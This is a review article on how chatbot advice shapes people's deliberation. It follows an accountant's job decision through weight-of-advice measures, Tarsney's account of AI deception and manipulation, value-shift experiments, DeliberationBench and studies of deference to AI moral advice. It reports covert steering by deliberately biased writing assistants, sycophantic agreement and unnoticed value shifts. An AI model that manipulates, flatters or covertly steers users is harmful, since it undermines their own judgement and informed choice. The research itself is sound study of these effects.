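# How AI advice affects human deliberation about preferences and strategy

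## What it means for advice to help or harm deliberation

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that learn from text and answer in ordinary language. People use them to write, look things up and decide what to do in their own lives. Researchers study how AI advice affects people's own thinking, drawing on older psychology research on advice-taking, philosophical work on manipulation and records of chatbot conversations.

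An accountant's firm offers her a better-paid post in another city and wants an answer by Friday, but her partner does not want to move. To decide, she has to deliberate, which means weighing reasons, evidence and her own values before settling on a judgement or choice. Values are general aims that guide a person's choices across many situations. Hers include financial security, achievement and loyalty to her partner, and she finds it hard to decide how much each should count this week. Her value priorities are the relative weights she gives these values at a given moment. A preference is narrower than a value because it ranks particular options, such as the new post above the old one. She also needs a strategy, which is a plan whose success depends on what other people do or on how events unfold. She could ask the firm for a one-year trial, but whether that is wise depends on how her manager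 takes the request and whether her partner would come along for a year.

She has four evenings for all this, and she knows little about the other city. Bounded reasoning is reasoning within limits of time, attention, knowledge or computing capacity, and everyone's reasoning is bounded to some degree. Advice can help largely because of these limits, since an adviser may supply a fact she lacked or an option she had not thought of. But advice can also do damage because of them, since someone short of time and knowledge will have trouble checking it.

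So she describes the situation to a chatbot, as many people do. The Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, released a poll of 2,000 British adults in October 2026 in which 21% used chatbots for personal guidance, according to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined roughly 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026 and classed about 38,000 of them, or 6%, as personal guidance, meaning that people asked what they themselves should do.

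Suppose the chatbot recommends the move. If the accountant uses the recommendation in forming her judgement, that is reliance, which is not wrong in itself. Overreliance is following advice that she should have rejected. Deference is adopting the conclusion because the chatbot recommended it, whether or not its reasons convince her. An observer who sees only her decision cannot tell whether she was persuaded or deferred. Dependence is a lasting pattern, developed over time, of turning to the adviser for judgements one would otherwise make oneself. Researchers who study real conversations also use two other terms. Oracle use is asking an AI system for the decision itself on a subjective personal question. Disempowerment potential is the risk that a conversation leaves someone with distorted beliefs, inauthentic value judgements or actions at odds with their values.

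### How researchers measure influence

Psychologists had a standard way to study advice long before chatbots. In the judge-advisor design, a participant (the "judge") makes a numerical estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, give the usual formula for how much the advice counted:

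weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight is 0 if the judge ignored the advice and 1 if the judge adopted it outright. Suppose the accountant guesses that a flat in the new city costs $1,500 a month, the chatbot estimates $2,000, and she settles on $1,700 for her budget. The weight is (1,700 − 1,500) / (2,000 − 1,500) = 0.4, which means she moved 40% of the way from her own guess to the chatbot's estimate.

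The weight she gave the advice does not show whether it improved her estimate. If the true rent is $1,900, the advice cut her error from $400 to $200. If it is $1,400, the advice raised her error from $100 to $300. The weight is 0.4 in both cases because the formula does not include the true rent. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a study of forecasting with AI recommendations, therefore reports the accuracy of people's final forecasts separately from the weight they gave to each source.

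How much weight someone gives to advice therefore doesn't show whether they are being gullible or sensible. Averaging two independent, well-meant estimates usually beats relying on one, so moving about halfway towards the advice is often reasonable. People typically move only about 30% of the way, a habit that psychologists call egocentric discounting. Across 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, Bailey and colleagues found that people moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested low quality, 37% towards neutral ones and 48% towards those who sounded good. They point out that people can lose the benefit of averaging by discounting accurate advice that sounds poor or by giving too much weight to inaccurate advice that sounds expert. Both are real risks with a fluent chatbot, although the second is more obvious.

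The measure has other limitations. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) explains that an average weight of 0.3 can describe either someone who always moves 30% of the way toward the advice or someone who ignores it 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30%. The second person seems much more like someone who defers. The formula also fails when the adviser agrees with the judge, because the denominator is then zero. This is a problem for research on chatbots, because a chatbot that echoes the user's first opinion can make the user much more confident in it without changing the estimate.

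Many decisions involve choosing between options rather than giving a number. For these, researchers often use the switch fraction, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how often people drop their first answer and adopt the AI's. This measure also records only changes in people's answers. A questionnaire can't fill the gap, because what people say about an adviser can differ from what they do with its advice. Love and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which participants' stated trust in a decision aid did not match their use of it. Neither stated trust nor a changed answer shows how well someone reasoned.

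### A right answer, or a later verdict

Calling a movement an improvement requires a standard independent of the movement itself. The simplest standard is a known right answer. The rent has one, as do many laboratory questions, such as the distance between two cities or the number of coins in a jar. When researchers know the answer, they can distinguish appropriate reliance (taking good advice and rejecting bad) from overreliance and underreliance.

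The accountant's real question, whether to go, has no correct answer to check against. People may give advice more weight on such questions. When the adviser was described neutrally, participants in the studies that Bailey and colleagues pooled took more advice on subjective and uncertain estimates than on objective ones. Even where a right answer exists, reaching it is weak evidence of good deliberation, because someone who copies a correct figure scores as well as someone who works it out. Copying also leaves a person no better prepared for cases where the adviser is wrong.

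One could judge the decision itself by asking her two years later whether she endorses the move and the way she came to it. Endorsement would count in the advice's favour and regret against it. This test has the advantage of leaving the verdict to the person whose life it is. But she will never know how her life would have gone had she stayed, and bad luck, such as the firm closing the new office, can make a sound decision look like a mistake. More seriously, advice can change the values she later judges by. If a month of conversations taught her to prize achievement above loyalty, she might sincerely endorse the move partly because of the advice being evaluated.

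Ratings of current use are a poor substitute for that later verdict. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports a May 2026 survey of Americans. Among those who used AI for personal, social or emotional purposes, 59% called it very or moderately helpful in making personal decisions, and 35% said their chatbot at times agreed with them too much. These answers are compatible because agreement is pleasant and can easily feel like help.

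### What the person would conclude under better conditions

A third approach compares where the advice left the accountant with where she would have ended up had she been able to think the matter through properly. The philosopher Christian Tarsney bases a definition of AI deception and manipulation on this idea in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024). His definition relies on the concept of "semi-ideal conditions". A person is in semi-ideal conditions for a question or choice if she has all the available relevant information in front of her and has had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult it is. "Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet.

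A statement is deceptive if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. Suppose the accountant gives a 50% chance that the new salary will leave her better off after the higher cost of living, and that she would say 70% with full information and enough time. An answer that tends to lower her estimate to 40% is deceptive. So is one that tends to raise it to 95%, because that leaves her 25 points off instead of 20. An answer that raises it to 85% also overshoots, but it isn't deceptive because it leaves her closer to 70% than she was. Choices have no such obvious measure of distance, so Tarsney defines manipulation using a ranking of options. Advice is manipulative if it tends to switch her from the option she would otherwise have taken to one that she would, under semi-ideal conditions, regard as worse in her actual circumstances.

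Several features of this account suit it to chatbots. It does not require anyone to establish what an LLM believes or intends. It also covers misleading truths, because a chatbot that listed only the advantages of the new post, all accurately, could count as manipulative. Finally, it judges advice by the person's own standard. Tarsney rejects measuring advice against what is objectively rational or good for her, because that would allow an AI system to mislead people for their benefit, for example by exaggerating what exercise does for their health in the short term. In practice, the system's developers or regulators would decide what counts as a benefit.

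Tarsney includes the "semi" for the same reason. Nobody can know what a perfectly rational and fully informed accountant would do, but we can at least give a real one good information and two free weeks. Tarsney therefore does not assume that the accountant draws the right conclusions from what she reads, or even that she deliberates well.

The drawback of this realism is that excellent advice will count as manipulative whenever it leads her away from a bad conclusion she would reach with the whole file in front of her. The test's conditions are also hard to specify. The public record on any city, industry or employer is far more than she can read, so someone has to select and order the material, and a different selection might change her answer. If an LLM does the selecting, the test relies on the kind of system it is meant to judge. Some of what matters most, such as how her partner would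 feel after a winter there, is in no public record. It is unclear when she has had enough time, or which answer to use if her view is still changing.

Tarsney also concedes that a direct test would be hard to carry out. It would compare people's baseline views, their views after exposure to the AI and the views they endorse in something close to semi-ideal conditions, across many people and questions. This would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model, and developers and their customers can produce new variants cheaply. Tarsney proposes gathering such evidence on a limited scale and using it to train automated systems that flag misleading statements and add context. DeliberationBench, a benchmark for the influence of LLMs on people's views, uses organised public deliberation to approximate semi-ideal conditions.

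Tarsney's test has a further gap, which matters more for deliberation than for deception. A 2021 paper by Kenton and colleagues, which Tarsney discusses, counts an AI system as manipulative if, among other things, it benefits from a response that it got by bypassing a person's rational deliberation. Tarsney prefers to look at where the person ends up, and so does not object to an adviser just because it is so trustworthy that people act on its word without deliberating. This seems right if the worry is that people will be misled. But an accountant who obeyed a reliable chatbot on every decision for ten years might lose the habit of deciding, even if the chatbot's advice passed Tarsney's test each time.

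### Comparison with human advice

A less demanding standard is to compare AI advice with the advice a person would otherwise have had. Friends and careers counsellors have blind spots too, and if a chatbot leaves someone thinking no worse than they would, much of the complaint against it no longer holds. This comparison is also fairly easy to test in an experiment. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), which predates today's chatbots, compared AI and human advice on four tasks. People responded more to AI advice on three tasks and more to human advice on the fourth, detecting sarcasm. Yet on the sarcasm task accuracy changed by the same amount with either source, so the more influential advice was not more useful.

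Evidence from outside the laboratory is mostly people's opinions. In the Social Market Foundation poll, 54% of those who used AI for personal advice found it more helpful than family and friends, and 30% found the two equally helpful. These respondents had chosen to use AI, and their ratings may reflect its patience and availability as much as the quality of its advice. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK* and found that respondents still trusted experts, online search, and friends and family more than LLMs on most topics.

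It is also unclear which human adviser AI should be compared with. The accountant's sister knows the couple and will be around for the consequences, a counsellor knows the job market, and the accountant's partner has a stake in the decision. For somebody with no one to ask, the fair comparison is with thinking alone. Human advice can also be poor, so AI advice that matches it may still not be good.

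Tarsney argues that AI systems should be held to a higher standard than humans. People tolerate some spin from each other because they expect it and can adjust for it, and because nobody is so much cleverer than everyone else that mild dishonesty gives them much power. Neither condition necessarily holds for an AI system that talks to millions of people and has earned their trust. A bias in a popular model could push far more decisions in the same direction than a friend's bias could. Tarsney gives the example of navigation apps, which drivers follow so blindly that the apps could easily steer them past particular billboards or restaurants.

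## Conversations that shift values without recommending a choice

An LLM can influence a decision without recommending anything, because it selects which considerations to raise and how much space to give each one. For example, someone who asks it what to consider before accepting a job could come away caring more about the job's rewards, even though the LLM left the choice to them. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, September 2026) reports an experiment that tested for this kind of influence.

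### Three dilemmas and a questionnaire

Rahman and colleagues gave 200 US adults three dilemmas each, one at a time, adapted from Reddit posts by people seeking advice. In one, which resembles the accountant's, someone must choose between a better-paid, more senior job in another city and staying where they are with a partner who likes the city. In another, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law to protect the family's reputation. In the third, a 23-year-old pays half his family's rent and is the main carer for a younger sibling with a learning disability. He has agreed to rent a place two hours away, although the family is increasingly short of money. In each dilemma, someone's own interests conflict with their ties to other people, and a sensible adviser could recommend either choice.

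After reading each dilemma, participants wrote at least 30 words of advice to the person and then completed a questionnaire about their own values. Nobody used AI for the first dilemma, which served as a baseline. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned 50 participants to each of four groups: ChatGPT (GPT-5.4), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and a control group. Participants with a chatbot discussed the dilemma until they had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed, and then wrote their advice. The control group read a fixed AI-written text instead. Nobody used AI for the third dilemma. The order of the dilemmas varied between participants so that a peculiarity of one dilemma could not produce the overall pattern.

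The screen introduced the chatbot as a "Thinking partner". Its instructions prohibited it from recommending an action, arguing for any value or settling the dilemma. Every conversation began with the same pre-written question about what was worth weighing, so that participants would not start by revealing a leaning that the chatbot might then agree with. The study therefore differs from experiments in which researchers instruct a chatbot to change people's moral views.

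The questionnaire is based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. Schwartz arranges 19 values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. They form four larger groups:

- Openness to Change: independence, new experiences and pleasure
- Self-Enhancement: achievement and power
- Conservation: security, tradition and conformity
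- Self-Transcendence: care for people close to oneself and for the wider world

Openness to Change and Self-Enhancement make up "personal focus" because they concern a person's own interests. Conservation and Self-Transcendence make up "social focus" because they concern relations with others.

The full questionnaire, the PVQ-RR, contains 57 short portraits of people. Respondents rate each from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Rahman and colleagues split the portraits into three sets of 19 and used one set after each dilemma, so nobody rated the same portrait twice. In a separate check with 100 people, scores from the short sets correlated with scores from the full questionnaire at 0.88 to 0.97.

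The main outcome was the difference between personal and social focus. If OC, SE, CO and ST are a person's average ratings for the four groups, then

personal focus score = (4 × OC + 3 × SE) / 7 − (5 × CO + 5 × ST) / 10

The weights are the numbers of portraits in each group. Suppose the accountant averages 4.2 on Openness to Change, 3.5 on Self-Enhancement, 4.0 on Conservation and 4.8 on Self-Transcendence. Her personal average is 3.9 and her social average is 4.4, so her score is −0.5, which means she leans towards social focus. Someone who rates every portrait one point higher than she does will get the same score, because the extra point cancels out. The score therefore measures priorities rather than a general habit of giving high ratings.

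### A shift that faded by the next task

Before using AI, all four groups leaned towards social focus, with average scores between −0.47 and −0.29. After the second dilemma, the three chatbot groups leaned towards personal focus. Relative to the change in the control group, their scores rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. Participants' scores had a standard deviation of 0.84 at the start, so these shifts amount to 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37 standard deviations (the effect size *d*). Earlier experimenters produced shifts of roughly this size when they deliberately tried to change people's value priorities, for example by asking them to list reasons for a named value.

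Most of the change was an increase in Self-Enhancement. Participants' raw ratings for Self-Transcendence hardly changed, and these values declined in relative terms mainly because other ratings rose. The conversations therefore seem to have made ambition more prominent without making loyalty or kindness much less so.

By the end of the third dilemma, the chatbot groups differed from the control group by −0.06 to 0.08 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The chatbot groups' scores had fallen by 0.20 to 0.27 points, but about a third of the gap closed because the control group's scores rose by 0.11, so it would be slightly too strong to say that the shift vanished. The gap also closed while participants were considering a new dilemma. Someone who keeps thinking about the same job offer all evening might hold on to the new priorities for longer.

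Participants drew on their chatbot conversations when they wrote their advice. Rahman and colleagues compared each person's advice with the messages from that person's chatbot and with messages the same model had sent to someone else about the same dilemma. The advice was closer to the person's own conversation in both wording and meaning. But participants did not detectably become more alike as a group. In a two-dimensional map of the advice texts, the dilemma explained 81% of the variation and the participant's group explained 0.6%. The researchers also did not detect any convergence on a common ranking of values. With 50 people per group, they could have missed a modest effect.

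Participants described themselves as somewhat more ambitious after the conversation, but the researchers did not score which way the advice went. This leaves a significant gap, because they do not know whether more participants told the job-seeker to move. The ChatGPT group's advice also became more tightly focused, with sentences closer to each other in meaning, and the other two groups showed weaker signs of the same change. The researchers did not grade the reasoning, so this change could reflect clearer or narrower thinking.

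### What the control group rules out

The control group saw the same screen, the same "Thinking partner" label and an AI-written text of about 350 words on the dilemma. They then wrote advice and filled in the questionnaire like everyone else. So the shift did not come simply from answering questions about values twice, giving advice on a difficult problem or seeing text with an AI label on it.

However, the text only restated facts and considerations from the Reddit post, whereas a live chatbot could bring up new ones. Participants with a chatbot also typically spent 3.7 minutes more on the second dilemma than the control group did, and they spent part of that time putting their own thoughts into words. The shift could have come from the new material, the extra time, the typing or the exchange itself.

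Rahman and colleagues suggest that the direction of the shift reflects a bias in the models. Earlier audits found that commercial LLMs tend to express the values of Western, educated and wealthy populations, who give relatively high weight to autonomy and achievement. Three models from competing companies moved people in almost the same direction, which fits this explanation. But the models also shared a prompt, an opening question and a set of dilemmas. Each dilemma was written in the voice of someone with an opportunity to pursue, and discussing it at length might lead people to take that person's side, whoever they talk to. Testing these explanations would require one group that discussed the dilemmas with another person and one that spent the same time thinking or writing alone. So far, the evidence shows that ten minutes with an LLM shifts reported priorities more than reading a summary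 does, but the effect may not be specific to LLMs.

### Decisions made during the shift

Even a change in values that fades within minutes could affect a decision, because people often consult an LLM when they are about to decide. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which the values active at the moment of choice were the best predictors of the choice. If the accountant talks to a chatbot on Thursday night and accepts the post straight afterwards, her priorities may be back to normal by the next morning, but she will already have committed to a job in another city. If she sleeps on it, a shift of this kind should matter much less.

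The same applies to any system that tries to learn what a user cares about by chatting with them. If it asks the accountant about her values at the end of a conversation, it may record her priorities at that moment as settled ones and use them in later advice. Rahman and colleagues recommend measuring people's values before the conversation or again after a delay.

None of this shows that the shift makes decisions worse. An accountant who habitually gives way to her partner might need a push to take her own ambitions seriously, and a ten-minute conversation could provide it. Her priorities before the conversation deserve no special weight either, since a bad day at work or a phone call from her sister could have affected them just as much. The worry is more that she probably won't notice the influence, so she can't decide whether she welcomes it. In the experiment, participants rated all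 three chatbots favourably, and their ratings did not predict how far their values had moved.

### Biased writing suggestions

Experiments with writing assistants show more clearly how little people notice. The researchers deliberately biased the AI, so the results show how an LLM can affect opinions, not how it ordinarily does. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. The others used an assistant based on GPT-3, an early LLM, which offered to continue their text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad.

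Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in their posts that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Some of this effect came from convenience, because accepting a suggestion saves typing, and the effect was larger among people who finished quickly. But it also appeared in a later survey with no suggestions to accept, where 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant called social media good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The shifts in attitude were small, at 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one.

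Only 30% of participants whose views the assistant contradicted noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, as did 10% of those who already agreed with it. Only about a fifth of the people it contradicted thought it had affected their argument.

Several members of the same team ran two follow-up experiments, reported in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., *Science Advances*, March 2026). *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some received suggestions from GPT-3.5 in favour of testing, some wrote unaided, and some first read a list of the AI's arguments. Those with the writing assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to the pro-testing position than the unaided group, on a five-point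 scale. Even the people who accepted none of the suggestions, about 30% of those with the assistant, shifted. Reading the arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

That comparison fills part of the gap in the study by Rahman and colleagues, whose control text contained nothing new. Here the list contained the AI's arguments, and the interactive version still moved people more than the list did. Timing may partly explain this, since people saw the list beforehand but got the suggestions while they were working out what to say.

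The other experiment used GPT-4 and tested whether warnings help. The researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people and, weeks later, had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. They told some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others straight afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift, according to Dolan and to Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, who is quoted in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

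Warnings may fail because, to correct for a bias, people have to recognise it in particular sentences and estimate how far it has already moved them. Most participants saw no bias to correct. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the mechanism. People may infer their opinions from what they have just written or adjust their opinions to match it, or the AI's arguments may come to mind more easily. The team measured only short-term effects.

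As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before he turns to AI. That seems sensible for the accountant too, although these experiments did not test it. If she wrote down what mattered to her on Monday, she could at least compare it with what she thinks on Thursday.

### Deliberative polls as a standard for influence

Ordinary conversations are harder to judge than those with a biased assistant that hides its bias, because people also change their minds after learning something true. An AI company that tried to prevent all influence would have to stop its models from informing anyone. Tarsney's comparison with semi-ideal conditions would require a costly new study for each question, whereas *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses existing studies.

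The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s. The organisers first survey a random, representative sample of the public on a set of policy proposals. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* explains that members of the sample then meet for a weekend. They receive balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups with trained moderators, and question experts and politicians who disagree with one another. Afterwards the organisers survey them again. The change in average opinion is meant to show how the public's views would change if people had the time and information to consider the issues properly.

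Hewitt and colleagues argue that this is a good standard because people can accept it without agreeing on the right answer about taxes or nuclear power, as long as they agree that balanced information and discussion with opponents are a legitimate way to change someone's mind. It is somewhat reassuring if conversations with an LLM move people in the same direction as a deliberative poll, and a reason to investigate if they move people in the opposite direction.

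The benchmark draws on four American polls from 2019 to 2023, with 2,460 participants in total, and covers 65 proposals under 12 topics. Half of the topics are political, such as tax reform, emissions targets and ranked-choice voting, and half concern how chatbots should behave. Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each of them a topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. All six date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced them. Three-quarters of participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest chatted with it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals under their assigned topic from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. According to the supplement to *DeliberationBench* (2026), the models' only instruction in the policy conversations was not to reveal their name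 or maker, so the study tested something close to their normal behaviour.

The conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of those who discussed a policy topic said that talking to the LLM had changed their views. Across the proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls. This association was statistically significant for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01), so it is unlikely to be a coincidence, but the p-values do not measure how close the match is. The travel group showed no such association, which suggests that it came from discussing the topic. However, the travel group was a third of the size of the other, so a weak association there would have been harder to detect.

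One difference between the polls and the LLM conversations was that the polls narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican on the political questions by 0.31 points, while the conversations left it about the same. Individual opinions also became slightly more spread out after the conversations, although the difference from the travel group was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be responsible, since a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear will do less to bring opponents together than a discussion among those opponents. They did not test this explanation.

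The six models had very similar effects on opinion, as the three models in the study by Rahman and colleagues did on values. Participants found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable and rated GPT-5 lower on most counts. The two models still influenced them about equally, so how good a conversation felt was again a poor guide to its effect.

### Whether a poll is the right standard for one person

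In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, written for a general audience, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt set the standard that an AI system should influence a user in much the same way as a deliberative poll would have influenced that same user. But their data consist of group averages, which can match even when the effects on individuals differ. If two people in a four-person poll move up by 3 points and the other two move down by 1, the average rises by 1 point. An LLM that moves all four up by 1 point matches that average, but it moves two of them in the opposite direction from the poll.

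Hewitt and colleagues partly address this problem by showing that the match with the polls also held within subgroups, split by party and by initial opinion. This makes the worst mismatches less likely, but it still compares groups rather than individuals.

The direction in which people's views move also doesn't show how a model moved them. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that a model could move people the "right" way with faulty arguments or a one-sided account, so they want developers to use the benchmark alongside tests of accuracy and balance. They treat a missing or negative association as a warning sign, but they don't want developers to train models to match the polls as closely as possible. An LLM might have better information than the briefing materials, in which case a departure from the poll would be an improvement. Experts also have to choose those materials, another random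 sample of citizens might have moved differently, and polls go out of date.

Political theorists have also debated how much authority such gatherings should have. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative and Participatory?*, opposes giving small deliberating groups the power to make political decisions, arguing that this would make the political system as a whole less legitimate. In later work she criticises "blind deference", in which citizens must accept other people's conclusions without working through the reasoning themselves. Goodin (2020), in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, replies that there are many reasonable ways to take account of others' judgement without deferring blindly. DeliberationBench can fit into Goodin's middle ground as long as people use a poll as evidence of how reflection tends to change opinion. It would no longer do so if a developer adjusted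 a model to steer each user towards the poll's result, because users would then be adopting the conclusions of a discussion they had never heard.

The objection is stronger for personal decisions. Tax policy is a shared matter, so the conclusions a cross-section of citizens reaches after a weekend's discussion have some bearing on what any one of them should think. The accountant's decision depends on how much achievement and loyalty matter to her, and a representative sample of Americans can't settle that. The benchmark would also miss the kind of shift in values that Rahman and colleagues found, because it measures opinions about policies.

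Researchers could still borrow the method by having small, moderated groups discuss the three Reddit dilemmas and then giving participants the same values questionnaire. If they also moved towards personal focus, the shift would look like an ordinary effect of talking a problem through. If they moved towards social focus, or did not move at all, there would be more reason to think the LLMs caused the shift in their users.

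## Advice on moral dilemmas

Someone promises to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it would fetch $300 online. An LLM recommends taking the higher price, and the seller comes to agree. The LLM's reasons may have convinced the seller, or the seller may simply have deferred. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used this and similar dilemmas to find out which usually happens.

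### Why it matters how advice persuades

Deference is often sensible, as when people believe physicists about exotic states of matter without checking their work, which most people do. But as Landes and colleagues point out, it is odd to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor says so. The belief might be true, but the person holding it can't say what is wrong with eating meat.

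This person lacks moral understanding, a grasp of why something is right or wrong. Understanding helps when circumstances change. For example, a seller who sees that the promise matters because the uncle is counting on the laptop will also see that it matters less if the uncle has since bought another one, while a seller who knows only the LLM's advice to keep the promise has to ask again. Philosophers have also objected that deference is inauthentic and that it slows a person's moral growth.

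Good reasons have none of these drawbacks and can come from anyone. If the seller judges them independently, it matters less whether the LLM is trustworthy or cares about the truth.

Some supporters of artificial moral advisers care mainly about results, and argue that people would behave better if they handed moral decisions to a more reliable judge. The argument is somewhat plausible for people who are in a hurry or biased in their own favour. But it holds only if people defer more to reliable advisers than to unreliable ones, which experiments can test.

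### From runaway trolleys to second-hand laptops

The first experiments on ChatGPT's moral advice used the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save five. bidt's *ChatGPT and the influence on moral judgement*, from a German research institute, describes one from 2023 with 767 participants. Their judgements tended to match whichever answer from ChatGPT they had read, although 80% said that it had not influenced them, according to Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*

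The same team ran a follow-up in May 2023 with 1,269 people, using answers that ChatGPT had given in December 2022. *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports that 70% of participants approved of pushing a stranger off a bridge to stop the trolley when ChatGPT argued for it, compared with 27% when it argued against it. When the recommendation came without arguments, the figures were 77% and 23%. ChatGPT later stopped taking sides on this problem.

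Landes and colleagues chose everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In their first experiment, 189 British adults read six dilemmas, such as the laptop sale and whether to skip a birthday party for a concert. Each dilemma came with four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Some participants saw only selfish advice and others only altruistic advice. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". Participants then rated what should be done on a 100-point slider from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

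Participants who read selfish advice answered about 13 points closer to the selfish end (p = .001). Whether the advice was attributed to the AI or the philosopher made no significant difference, even though participants rated the philosopher as more reliable (58 out of 100, versus 51 for the AI).

### An AI with a bad record

The next experiment tested whether people defer more to an AI they have come to trust. The 490 participants first answered either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car. Then they tried "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to be either very helpful or useless. One participant who asked the useless version about lazy teammates got suggestions about interpretive dance and potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the quality of the helpful version's advice at 38 and the useless version's at −33. Finally, participants saw advice on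 their original dilemma, presented as AdviceAI's, and answered the dilemma again. This advice came from the first experiment and was the same whichever version they had used.

Participants moved towards the advice by similar amounts in both groups. Relative to their first answers, selfish and altruistic advice pushed people 24 points apart when the AI had been helpful and 29 points apart when it had been useless, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .30). This counts against the idea that people could safely defer to a reliable AI, because participants gave about as much weight to an AI they had rated as terrible minutes earlier as to a helpful one.

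This shift may be unusually large, however. In the first experiment, advice attributed to the AI had a clear effect on only three of the six dilemmas. Landes and colleagues chose the laptop and car dilemmas from those three, so other everyday dilemmas would probably produce smaller shifts.

### Good reasons, no reasons and fortune-telling squirrels

The last experiment varied the reasons AdviceAI gave for its recommendation. All 663 participants used the helpful version, which then recommended the selfish option in one of three ways. One group read the original advice, which mentioned what the extra $100 could buy and suggested that the uncle would understand. A second group read a bare recommendation followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma, added to keep the text about the same length. The third group read absurd reasons, including that laptops might become sentient and that fortune-telling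 squirrels favoured the sale.

The absurd reasons backfired, moving people 7 points towards keeping the promise. The bare recommendation moved them 7 points towards the higher price. The reported averages imply that the original advice moved them about 10 points towards the higher price, but the difference from the bare recommendation was not statistically significant.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people do defer to AI moral advice, but one recommendation at a time, checking that each "seems good enough" and adopting it unless something is obviously wrong. The trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues fits this account, since removing the arguments did not make the advice less influential there either.

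### Whether this was deference

These experiments give good evidence that a recommendation can sway people even when it comes without reasons. It is less clear that they distinguish people who defer to the advice from people who are persuaded by reasons.

The main difficulty is that the conclusion depends on not finding a difference. A rough calculation from the reported statistics suggests that good reasons add between −1 and 7 points to the effect of a bare recommendation. An increase of 7 points would double that effect. The experiment was large enough to rule out a big advantage for good reasons but could easily have missed a moderate one.

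The "good" reasons may also have been weak. In the first experiment, participants rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100 on average, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice. If participants found the reasons weak, that could explain why the reasons added little, and stronger reasons might have had more effect.

A bare recommendation doesn't leave people without reasons, either. Anyone can see why selling a laptop for $300 is better than selling it for $200, and the neutral restatement mentioned both prices. A participant told to take the higher price might think again about the money and decide that it matters more than they first thought. They would be responding to a reason that the LLM didn't need to state. This explanation fits the result with the useless AI at least as well as deference does, because it would be strange for people to defer to an adviser they had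 just rated as terrible.

The last experiment also had no group that answered twice without advice. Participants started well towards the altruistic end, at 25 on a scale from −50 to 50, so some of the movement towards the selfish option could have come from reconsidering. The experiment with the useless AI is less vulnerable to this problem because it included advice in both directions.

Participants reported that the advice with good reasons made them rethink more than the bare recommendation did, yet their answers moved by similar amounts, so their reports don't show whether they were convinced or deferred. Changing the facts afterwards would reveal more. If the seller's main reason was the extra $100 and the online buyer then dropped the offer to $210, someone convinced by that reason should change their mind, while someone who had deferred would have no basis for deciding whether to.

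### Whether it matters who gives the advice

Wolff's doctoral dissertation, *What Should (A)I Do?* (2026), supports the finding that the adviser's identity makes little difference. In the first of its four experiments, 1,168 people, most of them German students, made choices in nine dilemmas. ChatGPT wrote the advice, which Wolff attributed to an AI for some participants and to a human moral expert for others. A control group received no advice, so the experiment can show whether advice changed choices at all.

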